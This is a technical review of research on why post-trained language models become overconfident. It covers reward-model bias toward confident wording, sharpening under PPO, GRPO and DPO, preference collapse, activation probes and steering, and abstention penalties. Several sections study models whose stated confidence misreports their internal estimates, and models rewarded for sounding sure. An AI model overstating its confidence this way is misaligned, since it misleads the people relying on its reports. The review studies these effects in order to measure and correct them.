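The first change, PPO-M, trains the reward model further to score preferred answers higher when their confidence is high and rejected answers higher when their confidence is low. Afterward, the Llama 3 8B reward model scored high confidence above low confidence for 64% of better answers and 38% of worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. When answers had no confidence scores, it still identified the better one about as often as before.

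The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the answer, gets the score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average of past scores $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores one point above average, 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and 10% confidence subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. This rewards confidence in good answers, but it is not a proper scoring rule, because a model that expects to score even slightly above average does best by stating 100%.

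Neither method needs an answer key, but both assume that an answer with a high preference score is likely to be correct. If raters liked an answer for its assured tone, these methods would teach the model to be confident in it.

The next table shows Llama 3 8B's results, averaged over six question sets, when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average.

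| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94% |
| PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 | Nearly 100% |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

When the biased reward model could score stated confidence, the language model learned to state maximum confidence almost every time, so its confidence carried almost no information about which answers were right. PPO-M and the variant with the original reward model used the same prompts, so the difference between them comes from the reward model. PPO-M had the lower ECE in all 24 combinations of language model, prompt style and question set.

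The paper says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT, but the results are less clear. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 combinations and fell in the other 13. Implied confidence rose in all 24, but only by about one percentage point on average, and gains in accuracy often outweighed the increase. The training prompts for ordinary PPO didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model could rarely favor high ones.

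Most of the overconfidence was present before reinforcement learning began. The SFT model's implied confidence was 94%, but its accuracy was only 51%. PPO-M corrected the reward model's bias and still left a 37-point gap between confidence and accuracy. In this experiment, the reward bias could make overconfidence worse, but it can't explain why the SFT model was overconfident to begin with.

A preference for confident wording also doesn't directly explain changes in token probabilities, such as the loss of calibration during OLMo 2's DPO training. A model can drop "I'm not sure" without putting more probability on its first-choice answer.

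## Testing whether optimization sharpens confidence without any rater

The optimization itself might make a model's token probabilities more extreme, whatever it rewards. Two ways to check are to work out which model the training objective favors and to look at training that uses no rater or reward model.

### Solving the penalized objective

Earlier sections used a formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few steps. For a given prompt, training looks for probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

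$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Adding a little probability to an answer $y$ changes this total at the rate

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right)$$

At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

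$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against that answer are multiplied by $e$, or about 2.7.

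### Sharper answers or bolder wording

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward, so answers to which the model already assigned higher probability earn more. The solution raises each old probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. With β at 1, it squares them, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. If the first answer is right 70% of the time, the model was calibrated before and is now overconfident by about 14 points.

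As explained earlier, a reward for correctness alone can also sharpen a model's confidence. On questions with a calibrated 70/30 split, the more likely answer receives 0.4 more reward on average, and with β at 0.47 this difference again produces an 84/16 split.

Suppose instead that confident wording earns a fixed bonus of β, whether or not the answer is right. If a model initially words 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong answers confidently, training raises those shares to 86% and 54%. The table compares this bonus with sharpening the choice of wording, for a model that gives equally many right and wrong answers.

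| | Before | After sharpening | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers worded confidently | 70% | 84% | 86% |
| Wrong answers worded confidently | 30% | 16% | 54% |
| Accuracy of confident answers | 70% | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 30% | 16% | 23% |

Sharpening and a bonus for confident wording are almost impossible to tell apart from right answers alone. They have opposite effects on wrong answers, because sharpening strengthens whatever the model already tended to do, while the bonus always favors conf
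ident wording.

The bonus doesn't change which answers the model gives or how often, so researchers can still use its sampled confidence, which is as well calibrated as before. Sharpening distorts those frequencies. It preserves the probability ranking of whole texts, so rescaling could in principle undo it, but it can change the ranking of meanings. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening whole texts favors openings whose continuations are less varied. If two answers are equally likely, but one has a single wording and the other has ten equally likely wordings, squaring the probability of each wording and renormalizing gives the first answer a probability of 91%.

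### Why RLVR is a useful test

In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so a rater's preference for confident prose can't affect the reward. Training still pushes the model toward a single answer. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this pressure comes from maximizing the average reward, and the penalty only counteracts it. The penalty is often tiny. One of the studies below set β to 0.001, so that a lead of just 0.01 in average reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, and another removed the penalty altogether.

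A model that has learned that an answer is right should give it nearly all the probability, so concentration isn't always overconfidence. If every correct text earns a reward of 1, the exact solution multiplies the probabilities of all correct texts equally, which preserves their variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to represent that solution, in which case a small β drives it toward a few outputs. The important cases for calibration are questions on which the model remains unsure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding only correctness encourages guessing on such questions.

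### Three comparisons before and after GRPO

Three studies from 2026 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples from seven tests. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and tested it on five sets of competition problems. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models on commonsense questions and content moderation. The table averages each study's results over its tests, and the last study's results over its models as well.

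| Study and signal | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO | ECE before | ECE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Know When You're Wrong*, token probabilities | 78% | 81% | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| Ma and colleagues, token probabilities | 49% | 60% | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Ma and colleagues, stated confidence | 46% | 57% | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, token probabilities | 80% | 86% | 0.182 | 0.133 |

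ECE fell in every row, although all three studies describe GRPO as bad for calibration. Accuracy also rose, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. In the results of Yaldiz and colleagues, accuracy rose by 6 points and ECE fell by 5, so average confidence hardly changed.

The starting models were already badly overconfident. They had been through post-training, which for Qwen3 ended with GRPO, according to *Know When You're Wrong*. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, that study's starting model had an average confidence of 99.4% and an accuracy of 84%, so further training could hardly have raised its confidence. Results like this show that GRPO failed to repair the overconfidence, but not what it would do to a calibrated base model.

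In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT did improve calibration, cutting ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. It also raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while GRPO left AUROC unchanged. On BoolQ, the SFT model's average confidence was 89.1% and its accuracy 89.3%. Since all three methods used the same questions and correct answers, the difference in results comes mainly from what each one optimizes. However, the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, so the SFT model had been trained on the kinds of question used to test its calibration.

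### A sign of sharpening in the verdicts

The clearest evidence of sharpening is in the detailed TriviaQA results in *Know When You're Wrong*. The model answered in its own words and was then asked whether the answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Training also included questions of this kind, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

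After GRPO, confidence averaged 0.2% on the half of the answers where it was lowest, although 24% of them were right. On the other half it averaged 99%, although only 85% were right. Average confidence over all the answers fell from 72% to 50%, slightly below the accuracy of 54%. A reward for sounding sure should have raised confidence throughout, but it fell almost to zero on half of the answers.

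A reward for correct verdicts favors saying "Yes" with full certainty whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. The position of the switch after GRPO also fits this. The study sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the starting model, average confidence jumped from 23% to 98% between groups that were right 24% and 34% of the time. After GRPO, it jumped from 1% to 96% between groups that were right 44% and 67% of the time, on either side of 50%.

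DPO produced nearly the same switch, also without a rater. In each pair for the multiple-choice questions and the verdicts, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong one. For the open-ended questions, the rejected answer was blank. A preference objective can therefore produce extreme confidence even when the preferred answers weren't chosen for their style.

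Such confidence is of little use for deciding which answers to check. *Know When You're Wrong* tested a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model.

### A proof that optimization causes overconfidence

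Ma and colleagues offer two proofs and more direct evidence of harm. As GRPO training progressed, the model's average confidence on one set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their other results for the same problems imply lower averages, at most 0.74 before training and 0.80 after, but confidence probably still rose. Across the five sets of problems, confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence.

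The paper also reports an overconfidence score that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. After GRPO, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, this score can't exceed the ECE, but the 0.362 for token probabilities is higher than the corresponding ECE of 0.248. The published scores are therefore probably averages over the overconfident answers alone. Such an average can rise simply because mildly overconfident answers drop out of it.

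The first proof concerns a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty. Ma and colleagues conclude that the best model must put all its probability on a single correct solution, but a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same perfect reward. A model that always gives a correct solution is also not overconfident on that question. They argue, but do not prove, that the model becomes overconfident because it stays just as certain on similar new questions, where its answer may be wrong.

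The second proof shows that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with calibrating it. Training for accuracy makes correct solutions more likely. If these tend to have higher confidence, average confidence rises, while better calibration would require it to fall. However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. Suppose a model is right half the time and has 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Moving 1 point of probability from wrong solutions to right ones raises average confidence by 0.1 points but accuracy by a full point, so the gap between them narrows. The conflict affects any attempt to lower confidence during training, but it doesn't imply that training for accuracy alone widens the gap.

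The proposed remedy is to train the solution and the confidence figure separately. The model writes its solution first, then the figure. The reward for the solution depends on whether it is correct, and the reward for the figure depends on how close it is to a target that combines the result of that attempt with the success rate of the whole group of attempts. Each reward changes only the probabilities of its own part of the text. This reduced ECE to 0.128, while accuracy, at 61%, was about the same as under GRPO. Without the separation, ECE was 0.258 and accuracy was 57%.

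The target could still leave the model somewhat overconfident, because the reward uses the absolute distance from it. If the mix is half and half and the model solves a problem 70% of the time, the target is 85% after a success and 35% after a failure. A model that can't tell its successes from its failures gets the best average reward by always stating 85%.

### Nothing calibrated to reinforce

To find out why GRPO didn't repair the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the starting models and recorded the probability of the token that gave the final decision. That probability was above 0.99 in between 95% and almost 100% of the samples, depending on the model and task. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's own outputs more likely than others, so they argue that it had no calibrated answers to strengthen.

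A lack of variety can't be the whole reason. The reward was 1 for any right answer, whether the decision token had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, so even if the samples had varied, it would not have favored the calibrated ones. The lack of variety matters more when the reward depends on confidence. Wang and colleagues found that a narrow range of stated confidence figures restricts what such training can explore. They therefore first fine-tuned the model to state a wider range, based on its own repeated attempts, and this improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

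In a second experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that had led to another answer. The decision changed to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the decision token's probability was still close to 1. So when the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, the token's probability mostly reflects what that reasoning concluded. It reveals little about whether the model would reach the same conclusion again, which sampled confidence would show.

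This weakens their comparison with SFT, which reduced the average ECE to 0.063. The SFT models answered without reasoning, so their decision token reflected all the uncertainty about the answer. The GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference could come from when the researchers measured confidence. Measuring sampled confidence for both, or running GRPO without the reasoning, would separate the effect of measurement timing from that of the training method.

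Their own correction trains the decision token directly. After a right answer, it pushes the token's probability toward 100%, and after a wrong one, toward an equal split between the options. Average ECE fell from 0.133 under ordinary GRPO to 0.085, and accuracy stayed at 86%. But the equal split is too high a target for wrong answers. On a two-option question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the average target for the chosen option is 85% ($0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5$).

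### An error in the algorithm

Some overconfidence after reinforcement learning may come from a detail of GRPO. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. They rewarded each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, a proper scoring rule under which honest predictions should earn the most on average. When trained to predict the results of gene experiments, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.29 with GRPO, but 0.04 or less with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO.

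GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the model's predictions are 80% and half are 95%. When the event happens, the 95% predictions get 0.17 more reward than the 80% predictions. When it doesn't, they get 1.39 less. On average, the 80% predictions get more reward, as they should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so training favors the 95% predictions, which get the higher reward four times out of five.

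In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every event with a chance above 50% and 1% for every event below it. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group fixed the problem in both experiments. These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always ruin calibration, since three versions of it produced calibrated predictions when the reward favored them.

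The same flaw doesn't easily explain the results with correctness rewards. If a question has one fixed answer and the reward is 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the question counts in training but not which answers training favors. In that case, the reward itself does nothing to preserve the model's uncertainty.

### Preference collapse

Training on raters' preferences can sharpen a distribution even if the raters don't care about tone and the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of a model that suggests a drink. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, and the reward model has learned this exactly. With β at 1, training on its scores multiplies the odds of coffee by 7/3. If the starting model already suggested coffee 70% of the time, the trained model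 does so 84% of the time. It would match the raters only if it had started at 50/50. With β at 0.1, training on the same scores multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and the model almost never suggests tea. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse.

The proposed correction replaces the usual penalty with a reward for varied output, so the solution becomes $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which matches the raters' preferences. Without further changes, this correction made the small model OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. A revised version applies the correction only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

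A model that matches its raters can still be miscalibrated. If 70% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matches them perfectly gives that answer a probability of 70%. Xiao and colleagues want models to match raters only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference collapse carries over to factual questions, so that a model puts nearly all its probability on one option of a multiple-choice question. They tested four models trained with DPO or RLHF, with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers lowered the ECEs to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly raised accuracy. But this doesn't establish that preference collapse was the cause, since SFT on correct answers also repaired the Qwen3 models' calibration after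 reinforcement learning.

Temperature scaling, a simpler repair in the same paper, gives a better hint. It divides all the log-odds between options by one number, which would completely undo a uniform sharpening of a calibrated model. It removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on questions like those used to choose that number. Uniform sharpening could therefore account for a large part of the error in these models, but something else must cause the rest.

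### Raters are not necessary, but they can add to the effect

GRPO with an automatic check and DPO with mechanically chosen pairs both left a model almost certain of answers that warranted much less confidence. Extreme confidence can therefore arise without raters who prefer confident answers. The evidence is weaker that RLVR can make a calibrated model overconfident. Every model in the three GRPO comparisons had already been through post-training, and the RLVR stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which made token-probability calibration slightly worse, came after DPO.

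Overconfidence under RLVR also does not rule out raters as a contributing cause in preference-trained models. In the solution of the penalized objective, rewards add in the exponent, so their effects on the odds multiply. A model that words 70% of its right answers confidently would do so for 84% after the sharpening in the first example alone, 86% after the bonus for confident wording alone, and 94% after both.

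## Separating a wrong estimate from a distorted report

When a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, its internal estimate may be wrong, or it may be misreporting a sound estimate. A reward for sounding sure would distort the report, while sharpening could also distort the estimate. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, stated confidence reflects both what a model knows and how accurately it expresses that knowledge.

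Economists can use bets to find out what people believe. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P happens than if Q happens must think P more likely, and a payment based on the Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can read and change every number the model computes.

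Four tests could help show whether the error is in the model's estimate or in its report. The first compares how well the model's confidence ranks its answers with how accurate its overall level of confidence is. The second compares the model's stated confidence with other signals, and the third varies the penalty for a mistake. Researchers have run versions of these three. The fourth, which uses combined claims, is still a proposal.

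### Good ranking at the wrong level

Inflating every confidence score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of answers, so AUROC stays the same. Confidence scores that are too high but rank answers well therefore suggest that the model contains information about which answers are likely to be correct.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides results that allow this comparison for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had an ECE of 0.50, which implies that about 39% of its answers were right if it was overconfident at every level. The researchers also discarded its least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. That average was 53%, compared with about 39% if its confidence were uninformative and about 76% if its confidence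 ranked the answers perfectly. Its stated confidence was therefore too high but still carried some information about which answers were right. GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of 91% and, by the same calculation, got about 7% of its answers right. Discarding its least confident answers gave an average accuracy of 5%, no better than discarding answers at random.

Good ranking can't settle the matter, because an internal estimate that was too high throughout would rank answers just as well.

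Stated confidence that ranks answers poorly doesn't prove that the model's underlying estimate is poor either, because the statement may lose information that the model has. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, while their stated confidence did so with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. Judged by stated confidence alone, these models would have seemed barely able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

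### Sampled answers and internal activations

Sampled confidence provides another check on stated confidence. If a model gives the same answer in 14 of 20 samples but states 95% confidence, its stated confidence is higher than its behavior supports. However, high agreement between samples doesn't show that high stated confidence is justified, because a model that has learned a false fact repeats it every time, and sharpening pushes agreement toward 100% regardless of accuracy.

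Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and answered the same way when asked again. Repeating the questions up to the fifth turn of the conversation corrected two answers, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. But when Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. The option to abstain revealed some doubt that repeated questioning had not, although the model also withheld most of its correct answers.

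A probe looks for the information directly. Researchers record the model's activations, a list $\mathbf{h}$ of thousands of numbers, on many questions whose answers they know. They then fit a weight for each number, and a constant $b$, so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

predicts whether the model's answer is right, and they test the result on new questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses this formula, cites earlier evidence that such probes often give better calibrated figures than the model's own words.

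Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the strongest claim of this kind, that miscalibration in stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each model succeeded in 50 attempts at each question. They then trained a probe to predict that success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence when asked how likely it was to solve the problem. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations (cosine similarity below 0.04).

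This was a base model, trained only on text, so the gap between the words and the information arose without preference training. Raters who reward confident-sounding answers may widen that gap.

Miao and Ungar then corrected the report with a technique called steering. They found the direction in the activations that distinguishes high stated confidence from low, and added enough of it on each question to bring the stated confidence to the probe's prediction. On math problems, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Directions taken from the base models also moved the stated confidence of the post-trained versions, from 11% to 96% in Llama's case.

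The comparison favors the probe, because the researchers fitted it to the model's actual results but did not adjust the stated figures. Rescaling those figures on the same questions would have removed part of the error without any hidden information. The probe may also detect how hard a question is, which someone good at judging questions could do without knowing anything about this model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) controls for the simplest cues. On 7,227 trivia questions, the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether the model's second answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Subtler cues, such as the obscurity of a subject, could still help a probe.

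Larger models have shown less hidden knowledge. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found that a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.66, the same as a combination of the model's token probabilities and two kinds of stated confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an AUROC of 0.59 for a probe just before the answer and 0.62 for token probabilities. The stated confidence of these models left out information that their token probabilities contained. These results may differ from Miao and Ungar's because predicting a success rate over 50 attempts is easier than predicting whether a single multiple-choice answer is right.

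High accuracy also doesn't establish what a probe measures. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier probe for true and false statements whose accuracy fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged later in the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model would keep its answer. On four other models, this pattern didn't hold up on new questions.

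### Raising the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model never gains by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth could score it below an answer containing falsehoods. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

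This argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it sounds sure, because a guess labeled "10% confident" would earn the same point as one stated with certainty. It also rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment that trained models under different grading schemes.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

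$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the probability $p$ that the answer is correct is greater than the threshold $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers and abstains when it should at every threshold. Researchers can check this without asking the model for a percentage.

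The same rule could separate a wrong estimate from a distorted report. Suppose a model states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, and the threshold is 80%, so a wrong answer loses 4 points. If the model's internal estimate is 95%, answering has an expected gain of 0.75 points by that estimate. If its internal estimate is 70%, answering has an expected loss of half a point, and the model should abstain whatever figure it states. A researcher could raise the threshold until the model stops answering and infer its internal estimate from that threshold.

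That inference works only if the model responds to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points on three sets of questions. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. It is more likely that the models ignored the penalty than that they were almost certain of their answers on an exam where they were usually wrong. If they did ignore it, their choices are not evidence of their estimates.

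Wang, Zhou and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if it had applied the optimal rule to its own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's rescaled score would have risen from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. They conclude that the stated confidence is often useful but that the models fail to use it. However, all ten models would still have scored below zero, the score for always saying "I don't know". The gains could come from abstaining more often, even if stated confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

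Models respond better to a stated confidence threshold than to a penalty from which they must work out the threshold themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* told four models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and they abstained more as it rose. Their choices still don't give a usable estimate of confidence. When GPT-4o's token probabilities, corrected for overconfidence, gave an answer an 80% chance of being right, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. It should have kept answering up to 80%. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained with the same prompt, so the researchers had to generate 20 rewordings and pick the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. An estimate inferred from such choices depends heavily on how the researcher words the rule.

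*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, adds that an incentive to answer when the estimated chance of being right is above a threshold doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is accurate. A model with a wrong estimate can apply the threshold perfectly and still lose points.

### Whether choices follow stated confidence

Kumaran tested the link between stated confidence and the choice to abstain, without any penalty. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before the prompts mentioned abstaining. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 comparisons. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

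This kind of difference can arise even when stated confidence is an undistorted estimate. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it abstains but only imperfectly predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

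Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect a tendency to stand by an answer, and this tendency has little to do with whether the answer is right. Kumaran also found the tendency in Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, where earlier work had located the source of the stated confidence. Before the model had seen the option to abstain, a probe on these activations predicted whether it would do so with an AUROC of 0.94. Adding a direction associated with stated confidence to the activations changed how often the model abstained.

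This suggests that overconfidence is not only a matter of wording. If training had only taught the model to state higher numbers, its choices should have followed the better information in its token probabilities. However, the model could see its own answer both when it rated the answer and when it made its choice, so the ownership effect could have raised its confidence both times. The check is also weaker for reasoning models, whose token probabilities often predicted correctness less well than their stated confidence did.

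Kumaran's result is compatible with the failure to respond to penalties. A model can abstain only on the answers it rates lowest and still use the same cutoff whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 100.

### Asking about several claims at once

One could adapt Snowberg and Wolfers's compound-bet test to a language model by asking for its confidence in each of several answers and then for the chance that all of them are right.

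Suppose a model states 70% for answers that have a 50% chance of being right, and it is then asked for the chance that three independent answers are all right. The true chance is 12.5%. If the model's estimates are wrong, it multiplies three 70% estimates and states 34%. If its estimates are sound but its reports are inflated, it correctly gets 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7, and then inflates that result. Stating 70% for a 50% chance multiplies the odds by 7/3. The same shift turns odds of 1 to 7 into 1 to 3, so the model states 25%.

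| Independent answers | True chance that all are right | Each part distorted, then multiplied | Final figure distorted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 44% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that the distortion shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every probability. A distortion that doubled the log-odds would leave 50% unchanged and turn 12.5% into 2%. So a researcher would first have to measure how the model states small chances as well as large ones, as Snowberg and Wolfers did when they estimated their functions from win bets at all odds. The questions should also come from unrelated subjects, so that one right answer doesn't make another more likely.

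The main difficulty is that a model may multiply its own stated numbers. Suppose its estimates for three independent events are sound, but it has learned to write an inflated 70% for each. Asked for the probability that all three happen, it may write "70% × 70% × 70%" in its reasoning and report 34%, as it would if the estimates had been wrong. Asking each question in a separate conversation and turning off written reasoning would make this less likely, but the model might still combine the inflated figures internally.

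The opposite result is ambiguous too. A model with a distorted sense of probability might estimate the combination as a single event, without considering the parts, and arrive at 25%. The racetrack test has the same weakness.

Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by testing a model with a known fault. They would take a well-calibrated model, fine-tune it to overstate its confidence in single answers, and then ask it about combinations of answers. If the model gave 34%, the test would fail to detect a distorted report that was known to be present.

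### How coherent models' probabilities are

No published study appears to have run the conjunction test, but several have checked whether models' probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability theory. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical reason this matters, which is that incoherent probabilities expose a bettor to a sure loss. Someone who puts 60% on an event and 60% on its opposite would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one on each outcome. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the bettor loses $0.20 either way.

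*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's judgments of related events systematically broke the rules of probability, in ways that resemble human errors. GPT-4's answers to a repeated question also varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, as people's do.

Newer models mostly pass the simplest check, that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But passing doesn't help locate an error. In the example above, either kind of model would pass, because 34% and 25% are both below 70%.

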